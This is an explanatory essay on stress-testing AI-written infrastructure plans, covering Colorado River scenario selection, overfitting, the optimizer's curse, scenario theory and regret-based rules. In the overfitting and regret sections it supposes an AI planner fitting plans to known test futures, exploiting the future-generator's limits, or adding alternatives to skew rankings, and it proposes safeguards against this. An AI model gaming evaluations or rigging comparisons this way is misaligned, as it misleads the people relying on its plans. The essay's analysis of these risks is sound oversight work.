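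These are rates per future, and each future lasts 30 years. A drought with a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting in any given year has about a 3 percent chance of starting within 30 years, so it would turn up in about 12 of 400 random futures. A random set of that size is therefore likely to include what engineers call a thousand-year drought, but much less likely to include rare combinations, such as that drought beginning just after an earthquake has closed the main aqueduct.

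### How analysts chose the Colorado sequences

The 67 percent and 0.75 percent figures do not apply to the Colorado River analysis, because analysts assembled its 400 streamflow sequences from five sources instead of drawing them from an agreed distribution. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of the draft impact statement, describes how they did this.

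| Source | How researchers made the sequences | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | Flows from 1988 to 2023 in their original order, starting from a different year each time | 36 of 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate model projections for two levels of greenhouse gases, converted to river flow | 64 of 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Past flows adjusted for a continuing decline and larger swings between wet and dry | 100 of 100 |
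| Paleo Drought Resampled | Flows from a drought of 1576 to 1600, reconstructed from tree rings and shuffled | 50 of 100 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Flows from older climate models, with wet and dry years ordered as in the tree-ring record | 150 of 5,600 |

The analysts used all 200 sequences from the first three sources. They picked the other 200 with the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which repeatedly adds the candidate least like anything already in the set. Suppose the set contains sequences with average flows of 11, 13 and 15 million acre-feet a year, and the candidates average 9.5, 12.8 and 17. The distance from each candidate to its nearest neighbor in the set is 1.5, 0.2 and 2. The algorithm adds 17 first, recalculates the distances, and then adds 9.5, leaving the most ordinary candidate, 12.8, for last.

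The real calculation used 13 statistics, including the driest and wettest single years, the driest and wettest periods of 5, 10 and 20 years, and the overall average. Many of these statistics rise and fall together, and the distance measure accounted for that.

The algorithm selects unusual sequences, so the set is more likely than 400 random draws to include a disaster that is rare because of extreme flows, but not one that is rare for some other reason. None of the 13 statistics measures when a drought occurs, so a sequence that begins with its worst drought can have almost the same statistics as one that ends with it. The timing matters a lot for Lake Powell because a drought in 2027 would start with the lake already low. The Stress Test sequences do vary the timing, but only of droughts since 1988.

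### Which extremes count as plausible

An algorithm that searches for unusual candidates will pick the least believable ones first unless someone removes them. Before the last step, the analysts discarded 996 of the 5,600 CMIP3 candidates as too wet, to keep "dubious high flows" from making the whole set wetter. They discarded any candidate that exceeded the wettest sequence in three of the other sources on any of four measures, such as an average flow above 16.47 million acre-feet over 30 years. The appendix describes no similar limit for very dry candidates.

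The filter removed very wet projections from the older climate models but left similar ones from the newer models in the test. The analysts based the limit on three sources other than CMIP5-LOCA, which they kept whole and which supplies most of the wettest sequences in the final set. Average flow across the 400 sequences therefore still ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year.

The finished set leans toward drought. At least half of the sequences contain a ten-year period drier than any on record, while at most about a quarter exceed the record for wetness over any of the periods examined. This emphasis is reasonable for a river that has been drying since 2000, but some of the bureau's goals, such as avoiding use of the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam, can fail in wet futures. Keeping a reservoir fuller protects against drought but leaves less room for a flood, so a test that includes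 few floods can miss failures caused by flooding and will tend to make that policy look safer than it is.

### How many futures it takes to rank plans

Simulating more futures takes more computing time, and one earlier robustness study of the Colorado basin ran continuously for two months. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, measured how many futures are needed to rank plans reliably. The dissertation starts with 463 policies for cutting deliveries from Lake Mead, each simulated in 500 futures. Bonham drew 30 smaller samples at each of nine sizes, from 50 to 450 futures, and checked whether they produced nearly the same ranking of policies as the full 500. Bonham required a rank correlation of at least 0.975, which was high enough for a sample to identify the same ten best policies.

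| What the policy is judged on | Futures needed, share meeting a goal | Futures needed, regret |
|---|---|---|
| Months with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 250 | 400 |
| Longest run of years with cuts | 300 | 400 |
| Largest cut in any one year | 50 | More than 450 |

The figure of 50 is low partly because many of the policies never cut deliveries by more than the goal allows, so they succeed in every future and tie for first place in any sample. Regret over the largest yearly cut was at the other extreme. Bonham measured it by how far a policy trails the best one in its worst tenth of futures, and even with 450 futures, only about a quarter of the samples met the standard. This measure depends on both the largest cut within each future and the worst futures overall, and its rankings changed with which futures were in the sample.

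These numbers are probably too low for anyone starting from scratch. A sample of 450 contains nine tenths of the full set, so its results are bound to agree closely with the full set's, and nobody knows how the policies would have ranked across 5,000 futures. The source of the futures can matter as well as their number. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four ways of generating futures for water users in the Colorado basin, based on recent history, climate projections, tree rings, and a wide range covering all three. The users' robustness rankings differed across the four sets.

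It is also much easier to get a stable ranking of policies than to find a rare disaster. If one policy fails in one of 500 futures and another never fails, they score 99.8 and 100 percent. A random sample of 250 of those futures has an even chance of missing the one in which the first policy fails, but leaving it out would barely change the overall ranking of 463 policies.

### Searching for failures

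Analysts can use directed search to look for failures instead of adding futures and waiting for one to appear. The simplest directed search keeps the plan fixed and changes the future to make the result as bad as possible. John Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, tried this on World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. He found small changes in the model's assumptions that had powerful effects when combined.

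This method needs a range for each input but no probabilities. But if the city lets the program choose any rainfall, it will choose 30 years without rain, a future in which every plan would fail. The analysts therefore have to set limits, such as allowing no ten-year period drier than the worst in the tree-ring record.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail instead of the worst. The program chooses a disturbance at each step of the simulation and learns from repeated attempts, earning a reward for causing a failure and losing points for each improbable choice. Among all the paths that end in failure, it tries to find the one with the highest value of

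Σ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability of the disturbance at step t. Ritchie Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, used it on a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft. It was significantly better than random simulation at finding near-collisions, and the ones it found were more likely to occur.

For the water plan, the program would choose each year's rainfall. It might find that two five-year droughts with one wet year between them are worse than a single ten-year drought, because the rule treats the wet year as a recovery and cancels the farm contracts. Engineers could understand and fix that fault even if they did not understand the rest of the rule.

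Importance sampling estimates how often a plan fails. Analysts deliberately draw dangerous futures too often, then give each one less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ p(s) / q(s), summed over the futures s in which the plan fails

Here p(s) is the future's real probability and q(s) is its probability in the test. Suppose a severe drought occurs in one future in 1,000, and the analysts sample it 100 times as often. About 40 of 400 draws will then contain it. If the plan fails in all 40 and nowhere else, each failure has a weight of p(s)/q(s) = 1/100, so the estimated failure rate is 0.4/400, or 1 in 1,000. Ding Zhao and colleagues (2017) applied the method to automated cars facing drivers who cut in front of them. They estimated crash rates with 2,000 to 20,000 times less simulated driving than ordinary sampling would need.

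Zhao and colleagues had records of how real drivers change lanes, but a city has no comparable source for p(s) over the next 30 years. It can still weight the same runs with each party's probabilities and see whether the answer changes much. If the analysts use importance sampling to oversample droughts but the plan's main weakness is floods, they will see fewer failures than they would have by drawing at random.

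If a search finds a believable failure, the city has a good reason to reject or revise the plan. It is much harder to interpret a search that finds nothing, because the program may have become stuck in one part of the space, and this method has no equivalent of the 3/n limit for bounding the remaining risk.

### One ruinous failure in a thousand

Suppose the water plan succeeds in 999 futures and leaves the city without water in one. Whether the council should reject the plan depends first on the cost of fixing it. If a $50 million emergency pipeline would prevent a $20 billion disaster, it is worth building, on average, whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 400. Four hundred successes in random futures could not rule out a chance that small, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3 in 400. The decision may therefore depend on a probability that the test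 cannot measure, and the council has to use other evidence, such as how often similar droughts appear in tree rings.

Economists have disagreed about how much weight such remote disasters deserve. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times as costly but only five times as rare. A $1 billion disaster with a 1-in-100 chance adds $10 million to the average loss, a $10 billion disaster adds $20 million, and a $100 billion disaster adds $40 million. The rarest disasters add the most, so the total depends on where the analyst ends the list. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change may follow this pattern, which would make the results of ordinary cost-benefit analysis depend heavily on how analysts treat the extremes. William Nordhaus replied that the argument requires special assumptions about how slowly the probabilities shrink and how strongly people dislike extreme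 losses.

A determined search will find a ruinous future for any plan, including the city's present arrangements, so rejecting every plan that has one is unworkable. It is more useful to ask whether another plan would survive the same future, and what that would require. Maven's Notebook, a California water news site, reports that Laura Lamdin, an engineer at Southern California's main water wholesaler, told its board members that users would need to cut more than 4 million acre-feet a year if the Colorado's flow averaged only 8.5 million. No alternative in the draft planned cuts that large. An official of the Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged at a public meeting that "in critically dry periods, all alternatives have unacceptable performance." Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), specialists on the river, responded by asking the bureau to describe a plan that would work in those conditions,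 even if it had no political support, so that the public could see what it would require.

They also disputed that such conditions are a remote possibility. By the bureau's own categories, half of the years from 2000 to 2025 were dry or critically dry, and flow averaged 10.8 million acre-feet over the last six of those years. They wanted the bureau to judge the alternatives mainly on dry and critically dry futures.

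Other objections concerned assumptions about people and rules. Castle and colleagues argued that the projected Upper Basin water demand, 40 to 50 percent above recent use, was unrealistically high. They said it exaggerated the risk under every alternative and shifted more of the burden to the Lower Basin, but conceded that it did not appear to have a large effect on the main results in dry years. The State of Colorado (2026), which is in the Upper Basin, objected to "fictitious" water in the simulation of the Supply Driven alternative. When Lake Powell is too low to make its required release, that alternative adds "gap water" to the system and tracks it for release in later years. If the state is right, the simulation overstates the alternative's performance most in the futures that matter most for assessing the risk of disaster.

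The parties also differ in how much risk they will accept. Shanti Rosset, who manages the Southern California wholesaler's Colorado River program, said that the Upper Basin does not want Lake Powell below certain levels under any conditions, while the Lower Basin is generally more tolerant. She expected the more extreme sequences to make every alternative look less robust and to make agreement harder to reach.

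No party with a stake in the result should be able to rule out a future as implausible on its own. A city could let every party add futures, require a published reason for removing any, and settle the list before anyone sees how the plan performs. It could also run the rejected futures and report them separately, as the bureau could have done with its 996 wet sequences. The AI system that wrote the plan can suggest additions, but it should not write the filter, for the same reason it should not write the simulator.

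Even with a fair procedure, the council must decide how much risk is acceptable. Mark Gold, who chaired the meeting where Lamdin spoke, had never met an elected official who was comfortable discussing that question. He thought it easier to ask officials about outcomes, such as how often Lake Mead may fall below a given level, but expected that they would still have to set the limit.

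## Plans fitted to the futures they are tested on

The 0.75 percent limit after 400 clean runs applies only if someone fixed the plan before drawing the futures. An AI planner may instead try thousands of versions on the same futures and submit the one that scores best. The argument's fourth premise is that the planner did not fit the plan to the tests. This premise can fail even if nobody intends to mislead the city, because the best score is often partly due to luck.

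### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 candidate water plans, and each would leave the city short of water in 5 percent of all possible futures. Analysts test every plan in 100 random futures. The chance that any given plan succeeds in all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059

so about six of the 1,000 plans will have a perfect record. The city adopts one of the six. In another 100 random futures, that plan would fail about five times, the same as any of the plans the city turned down.

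The calculation assumes that analysts drew each future independently and that nobody used these futures to write the plans. The average number of perfect records is six even if the plans' failures are related, but the spread around that average changes. If the plans' failures are unrelated, at least one plan will almost certainly pass in every future. If the plans all fail in the same futures, there is a 0.6 percent chance that all 1,000 have perfect records, and otherwise none do. Plans from a single search tend to be variations on one another, so their failures usually overlap, but not completely.

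Testing still helps when some candidates are better than others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans fail in only 1 percent of futures. Each of those ten has a 37 percent chance of a perfect record, so about four will have one, along with about six of the other 990. Testing raises the share of good plans from 1 percent of all candidates to nearly 40 percent of those with perfect records, but a plan with a perfect record is still more likely to be an ordinary one.

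Analysts can correct for selection if they know how many plans, K, were in the running. They divide the allowed chance of error by K:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 / K

For a single plan that succeeds in 100 futures, the upper limit on the failure rate, p, is 3.0 percent. For the best of 1,000 plans it is 9.4 percent, and for the best of a million it is 15.5 percent. The limit rises slowly, so the test is still useful after a large search. But K has to include every plan the search could have submitted, and a planner that builds new plans from its best earlier ones could have produced an enormous number of different plans.

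### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

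The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* that the curse weakens more slowly than they had first thought. An error in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small.

| Gap between the true values | Chance of choosing the best option (percent) | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
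|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 2, people choose the best option 92 percent of the time but still overestimate its value by 0.21 on average. A city could likewise choose the best available plan and overestimate how safe it is.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust each estimate toward what people would have expected before seeing it. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, another paper took a similar approach a year later. For the water plans, the adjustment would be

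corrected failure rate = average rate + w · (plan's rate − average rate)

where w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between plans. With 100 futures and an average failure rate of 5 percent, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the plans' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, w is about 0.46, and a plan with no failures gets a corrected rate of 2.7 percent. If the plans are all equally good, w is zero and the corrected rate is 5 percent.

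Analysts can estimate w by checking whether the scores vary more than chance would explain. They need every candidate's score to do this, so the city should ask for every plan the AI system tested, including the ones it discarded.

### Counting the adjustable numbers

A search does more than pick from a list. It adjusts the numbers in a plan until the plan just succeeds in all the futures it has. A branch of optimization theory called the scenario approach limits how often such a plan will fail in new futures. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the main result. If a planner adjusts d numbers to find the cheapest plan that succeeds in N random futures, and V is the plan's true failure rate, then

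P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i futures out of N.

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points on a page and the narrowest straight strip that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip: its slope, height and width. The theorem gives 99.999 percent confidence that the strip also covers at least 99 percent of the distribution that the points came from, whatever that distribution is. Only three of the points determine the strip, so removing any other point would leave it unchanged. In general, at most d of the futures determine the plan, and the others act much like a test that the plan has passed.

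For 400 futures and 95 percent confidence, analysts set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the limit ε. With one adjustable number, the limit is 0.75 percent, the same as for a plan fixed in advance. It rises to 6.9 percent with 20 adjustable numbers, and lowering it to 0.75 percent would then take about 3,700 futures.

The theorem requires futures drawn independently from a single distribution, which can be unknown. The problem also has to be convex, which means, among other things, that if two plans succeed in a future, any blend of them does too. The city's problem is not convex, because a pipeline or a desalination plant might get the city through a drought, but half of each would supply no water. The plan also has too many adjustable numbers, since the theorem guarantees almost nothing when a planner fits 400 numbers to 400 futures.

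*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to non-convex problems and to plans with several goals. Its main limits replace d with a quantity that analysts observe after the search, roughly the number of futures that would have been enough to produce the same plan. A rule with several hundred conditions might depend on only 15 difficult futures, and would then have a much better limit than its length suggests.

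The extension covers the risk of missing each goal and the risk of missing at least one. If the city has five goals and a 2 percent limit for each, adding the limits gives a 10 percent limit on the risk of missing at least one. Garatti and colleagues get a lower limit by assessing the risks together, which rules out some combinations where all five risks are at their worst. Some of their limits hold regardless of the number of goals.

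They replace convexity with conditions on how the planner responds to data. The order of the futures must not matter. Adding a future must change the plan if the plan fails in that future, and must leave it unchanged otherwise. An exact optimization can meet these conditions, but they may not hold for an evolutionary algorithm that takes random steps or for a language model that rewrites the whole plan whenever it receives new data.

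The scenario approach is most useful where data are scarce, because planners can use the same data to design a plan and assess its risk. Simulated futures often take so little computing to generate that a simpler method is possible. The city can set aside 400 futures that the planner doesn't see and use them only to test the finished plan. If the plan succeeds in all 400, the 0.75 percent limit applies however complicated the plan is.

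### Reservoir rules in unfamiliar years

Searches for reservoir rules often overfit, tuning the rules to the particular order of floods and droughts in the data. Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross‐Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting*, tested two remedies from machine learning on Folsom Reservoir in California. In cross-validation, analysts set aside part of the data and choose the rules that do best on it. In bagging, they fit many rules to randomly resampled versions of the data and combine the results. Cross-validation together with some forms of bagging improved water supply and flood protection in flow sequences that weren't used to fit the rules, with no extra computing.

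In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) measured overfitting at 14 California reservoirs. They used an algorithm to tune rules that store more water and rely on 14-day forecasts to make room before a flood. With data from 2013 to 2023, the tuned rules increased average storage by 8.1 percent of capacity and never released more water than the downstream levees could safely carry.

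The researchers then left out one year at a time, tuned the rules on the rest, and ran them in the missing year. Three reservoirs exceeded the safe limit on a total of 20 days: Pine Flat on 12 and Pardee on seven, all in 2017, and Exchequer on one in 2023. Average storage barely changed at most reservoirs, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would have missed the failures.

The algorithm had raised storage as far as the floods in its data allowed. All the failures came when several floods arrived close together, a pattern missing from that data. Taylor and colleagues then used flood records from 1994 to 2013 to cap how much water the rules could store. When they repeated the test, no reservoir exceeded the safe limit, and average storage fell by only 4 percent. This result is weaker evidence than the first because it came from the same years that had revealed the problem. Those years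 were also fairly mild. The largest inflow at Oroville, one of the biggest reservoirs, was about a 1-in-33-year event.

The choice of futures can matter as much as their number. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, tuned 34 numbers in the rules for three large California reservoirs on up to 50 climate projections and tested the rules on 47 others. In 13 of the 50, the existing rules fell far short of what perfect foresight could achieve. Rules tuned on those 13 alone did about as well in similar unseen projections as rules tuned on all 50. However, Cohen and colleagues scored only rules that beat the existing ones in every test projection, so the scores are probably higher than a rule chosen before testing would achieve.

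Studies of the shallow lake give similar results. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, searched for plans in a reference future and in four others, then tested all the plans in 1,000 futures. On most measures, many of the plans from the four other futures were more robust than those from the reference future. They had picked the four by comparing about 72 million combinations of difficult futures, but four futures chosen at random worked about as well.

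A search can still go wrong with a larger set of futures. Bartholomew and Kwakkel drew their 50 futures once and used them for the whole search. When the town set its discharges every ten years, this search produced plans with more economic benefit than the search in five separate futures did. But in the 10,000 test futures, those plans were more likely to push the lake past the point of no return, probably because plans with heavier pollution happened to score well in the 50 futures.

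### What the planner knows about the test

These searches overfitted by accident. An AI planner might also know the exact test futures or how analysts generate them, and each case needs a different safeguard.

| What the planner knows | Held-out futures | Fresh futures for each test | A limit on submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the futures it designed with | Effective if used once | Effective | Reduces the role of luck |
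| The test futures | No longer held out | Effective | Little help |
| How analysts generate futures | Share the generator's blind spots | Share the same blind spots | Little help |

Accidental overfitting is the easiest kind to catch. Testing plans in fresh futures stops the planner from learning the old ones, but this protection weakens if the city rejects a plan and invites another, because each new plan has another chance to pass by luck. Suppose every plan the AI system submits would fail in 5 percent of futures, and the city tests each one in 100 fresh futures and accepts the first with no failures. After 117 submissions, there is an even chance that the city has accepted one. If it tolerates up to two failures in 100, six submissions are enough.

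The city can allow for this by fixing the number of submissions in advance and dividing the permitted chance of error among them. With ten submissions, a plan would need about 700 successes instead of 400 to justify the same 0.75 percent limit. The city can use the same hidden futures for all ten if it tells the planner only that a plan failed and stops at the first success. The planner then doesn't learn which future caused a failure and can't patch the plan for it.

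That secrecy conflicts with robust decision making, which improves plans by showing where they fail. The city therefore needs one set of futures whose full results it can use to revise the plan, and another set that it keeps sealed until the final test.

A planner may know the test futures because analysts published them for all parties to inspect. A plan with several hundred conditions could then match the first few years of rainfall to one of these futures and follow a schedule written for it, filling the reservoirs just before a drought that nobody could have foreseen. A search for high-scoring plans could produce such a plan without anyone designing it. The plan would succeed in all 400 published futures but might do badly in any others.

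Testing such a plan on new futures would reveal the problem. To keep the process open, the city could publish the program that generates futures, have the planner submit its final plan, and only then draw the program's random starting number in a public lottery. Anyone could rerun the test afterwards. Simpler rules also help because they are harder to fit to particular futures. Partly to reduce overfitting, Taylor and colleagues gave each reservoir a straight-line limit on flood risk defined by two numbers, instead of the 14 used in an earlier study.

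The city can therefore largely protect the fourth premise from luck and memorized futures. It is harder to protect it from a planner who knows how the program generates futures. Suppose the program shuffles years from the historical record. No simulated year is drier than the driest on record, so a planner can keep just enough water for that year and use the rest. The plan will then pass every test on new futures from the same program. The planner has not cheated in any ordinary sense, since the plan does well in the futures the city chose.

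Keeping the program secret is weak protection because analysts use only a few standard methods to generate river flows, and a language model has probably learned about them from published papers. Limiting submissions also does little to stop a planner that doesn't need feedback.

Held-out data can miss the same conditions as the tuning data, even when nobody exploits the gap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their test projections may depend on the same climate models or emissions scenarios as their tuning projections. Mishra's randomly held-out bank records came from the same period as the records used for tuning, so testing on them did not show how the rule would perform once conditions changed.

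The reviewers can look for signs that a plan relies on the generator's limits, for example by making every year in the test 5 percent drier. If the share of successes falls from 100 to 60 percent, the plan probably has almost no margin beyond what the original futures required. The share would fall much less for a plan with a larger reserve.

A stronger check is to have a second team build a different generator after the planner has submitted its final plan. If the first team shuffled historical years, the second could use climate models or severe droughts from other regions. As with a second simulator, both teams may still overlook the same danger. If the plan passes the first team's test and fails the second's, the reviewers can find out which assumption it depended on. They must then decide whether the second team's futures are plausible.

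## Whether robustness tests favor cautious plans

A test can also reject a plan that would have served people well. The fifth premise of the case for testing AI-written plans is that the tests do not discard good ambitious plans. The objection is that a robustness test rejects a plan with large gains in most futures and losses in a few, but passes a mediocre plan that never fails. If so, people who test AI-written plans this way will mostly keep the cautious ones.

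Suppose an AI system proposes to rebuild a region's power grid in six years instead of upgrading it over 25 years. Planners expect electricity demand to double, but it could triple or stay flat, and construction could cost far more than planned. The table shows each plan's gain over 30 years, in billions of dollars, compared with keeping the present grid.

| Plan | Demand triples | Demand doubles | Demand stays flat | Flat demand and cost overruns |
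|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rebuild | 90 | 35 | 5 | −25 |
| Gradual upgrade | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Present grid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Where the caution comes from

Maximin ranks plans by their worst result, which puts the gradual upgrade first. It even ranks the present grid above the rebuild, because a gain of zero is better than a loss of $25 billion. The extra $50 billion that the rebuild would bring if demand tripled does not affect this ranking. Cai calls decisions made this way "often too conservative" and considers minimax regret less so.

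Regret compares each plan with the best plan in the same future, so a missed gain counts as a shortfall. If demand triples, the gradual upgrade gains $40 billion and the best plan gains $90 billion, so the upgrade's regret is $50 billion. The rebuild's largest regret is $30 billion, which occurs if costs overrun, and the present grid's is $90 billion. If the region requires a plan's regret to stay within $40 billion in every future, only the rebuild passes.

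Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the usual statistical test in science strictly limits one kind of error and controls the other less strictly. Regret treats both kinds alike and reflects the size of the loss from each. For the region, approving a bad rebuild and rejecting a good one are both errors, and regret includes the dollars lost either way.

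A performance goal can introduce the same caution. If the goal is to lose no money, the rebuild succeeds in three of the four futures, while the present grid succeeds in all four but gains nothing in any of them. If the goal is to gain at least $30 billion, the rebuild succeeds in two futures, the gradual upgrade in one and the present grid in none.

The table also favors the present grid because it measures every gain against that grid, so keeping it scores zero in every future and can't fail. The next table shows what the region would pay in total for electricity, construction and blackouts in the same four futures, again in billions of dollars.

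| Plan | Demand triples | Demand doubles | Demand stays flat | Flat demand and cost overruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rebuild | 210 | 185 | 145 | 175 |
| Gradual upgrade | 260 | 200 | 140 | 145 |
| Present grid | 300 | 220 | 150 | 150 |

Maximin now picks the rebuild, even though the plans haven't changed. The rebuild's highest cost is $210 billion, compared with $260 billion for the gradual upgrade and $300 billion for the present grid. The regrets are the same in both tables because switching from gains to total costs shifts every plan's result in a given future by the same amount.

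Maximin is still unreliable when it counts total costs. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes this problem for disasters that make every plan expensive. Suppose the planners add a solar storm that costs the region $400 billion with the present grid, $401 billion with the gradual upgrade and $402 billion with the rebuild. The storm is then the worst future for every plan, so maximin picks the present grid to save $1 billion in the storm, although that choice costs $90 billion if demand triples. The storm adds regrets of only $0, $1 billion and $2 billion, so the rebuild still has the smallest maximum regret.

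Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three plans and two equally likely futures, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, a difference of about 4 percent.

### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a measure of what caution costs in 2004. Their "price of robustness" is the performance that planners give up in the future they expect in order to have protection in others:

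price = f(x*, s₀) − f(x, s₀)

Here s₀ is the expected future, x* is the best plan for it, and x is the more robust plan, so the price is the robust plan's regret in the expected future. If the region expects demand to double, choosing the gradual upgrade over the rebuild costs 35 − 20 = $15 billion, but it improves the region's worst result by $30 billion, from a loss of 25 to a gain of 5. Planners who have probabilities can instead average the difference between the two plans over all the futures.

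*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) applies this definition to chemical plants. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey of the field, found that researchers had mostly measured the price of robustness case by case and had little theory to predict when it would be low.

*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on delivering humanitarian aid, shows why the performance lost by choosing a robust plan varies so much. In a road network with several good routes, planners can avoid a likely bottleneck with only a modest delay. In a network with one alternative route, avoiding the same bottleneck forces a long detour. The tutorial reports that the loss is often smaller than people expect in road networks like these, and recommends that planners always calculate it.

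*Revisiting the use of Robust Optimization for optimal energy offering* (2016) tested bids by power producers, who have to offer electricity before they know the next day's price. It used 45 cases from industry and Italian market prices from 2014. A small amount of protection against bad prices earned much more than either no protection or protection against the worst price in every hour. The comparison used the level of protection that earned the most for each generating unit, so a producer who chose less well might earn less. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the plan with the best forecast will earn the most.

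### Evidence from coasts and energy systems

In *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty*, Estevez, Feke and colleagues (2026) found that a regret-based rule led to more coastal adaptation than conventional rules did, which is evidence against a general bias in robustness tests toward doing little. They divided the world's coasts into segments and modeled how each would adapt to uncertain sea-level rise under the different rules, including one that minimizes cost.

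When the regret rule changed the choice for a segment, it usually led to more adaptation, mainly by moving people and property off land up to a higher elevation. Total adaptation costs were similar to those under the cost-minimizing rule, but flood damage was 3 to 50 percent lower.

The study assumed that every segment adapts immediately and compared only a few decision rules, so it can't show whether adapting in stages would have done better. The result also concerns plans that reduce an existing danger. Retreating from the coast is drastic for the people who have to move, but it is a cautious response to flooding. The study is therefore good evidence that minimizing regret does not favor inaction, but weaker evidence that it would favor a plan that creates a new risk, such as the rapid grid rebuild.

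Work on other problems suggests the same. Rennels and colleagues' regret test across 100 climate-economy models favored faster emissions cuts. *Timing Managed Retreat for Robust Coastal Adaptation Strategies* (Hegde, Pollack and colleagues, 2026) examines when communities that keep replacing eroded beach sand should move instead. Hegde told Dartmouth Engineering that "acting early can provide many benefits".

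The clearest test of an existing practice is in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025), where Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues studied how Switzerland should use its limited supply of wood residues, manure and other biomass to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. They simulated 1,000 futures and derived five new strategies from the results. They also tested the present use of biomass, mostly for heating buildings, in the same futures. The table gives regret in millions of Swiss francs a year.

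| Main use of biomass | Futures in which it is best (percent) | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and chemicals | 26.2 | 39 | 562 |
| Biomethane | 10.6 | 55 | 677 |
| Biofuel | 20.9 | 59 | 702 |
| Chemicals | 26.2 | 65 | 816 |
| Hydrogen | 11.7 | 186 | 593 |
| Present use | 0 | 3,206 | 5,310 |

The present use had a regret of at least 1,454 million francs in every future, well above the largest regret of any of the five new strategies, so it was always more expensive than all of them. Wiest and colleagues tested the new strategies on the same futures they had derived them from, which probably made the strategies look slightly better but could hardly explain so large a gap. The result assumes that Switzerland keeps its net-zero target.

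### What regret gets wrong

Measuring regret removes much of the bias toward inaction, but a few extreme futures can determine the result. Hydrogen has the second-smallest maximum regret in the Swiss table, although its average regret is by far the highest of the five new strategies.

The same weakness appears when planners can mix plans. Manski points out that minimax regret tends to split people between two uncertain treatments, while maximin gives everyone the same one. Suppose the region can rebuild some districts quickly and upgrade the rest gradually, with gains proportional to the share of districts under each plan. Under maximin, it rebuilds none of them quickly. Under minimax regret, it rebuilds 62.5 percent quickly, which lowers the largest regret from $30 billion to about $19 billion. That share depends only on the future in which demand triples and the one with cost overruns,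 so the gains in the other two could change considerably without affecting it.

Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this. If the problem is convex and planners can vary n quantities continuously, at most n + 1 futures determine the minimax choice, however many the ensemble contains. They conclude that such rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few futures.

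A plan's regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. In the coastal town's case, including a seafront resort changed which plan the town chose, even though it rejected the resort. Anderson and Zachary warn that bidders can exploit this by adding options that make a rival's regret look worse. An AI planner that supplies the list could do the same for the plan it prefers. People should therefore choose the alternatives before they see the scores, and report how the ranking changes if they drop any one of them.

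Power companies have used the rule for real decisions under the name "least worst regret". *The Scenario Culture* (2019), which discusses its use by Britain's National Grid, calls the evidence for the rule weak.

### Giving ambitious plans a fair test

The simplest way to test an ambitious plan fairly is to test the present arrangements against the same futures and count their costs and failures too. Grid planners already do something similar. The *ISP methodology* (2025) of AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity market, compares candidate plans with a counterfactual plan, tests versions that defer some projects, and ranks the candidates by both weighted benefits and weighted regret.

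The region can also ask the AI system to stage its plan. Suppose the region rebuilds a few districts in the first two years, then continues at full speed if costs stay under control or returns to gradual upgrades if they don't. The delay reduces the gain to $70 billion if demand triples and $30 billion if it doubles. The gain with flat demand is still $5 billion, but the loss from cost overruns falls from $25 billion to $5 billion.

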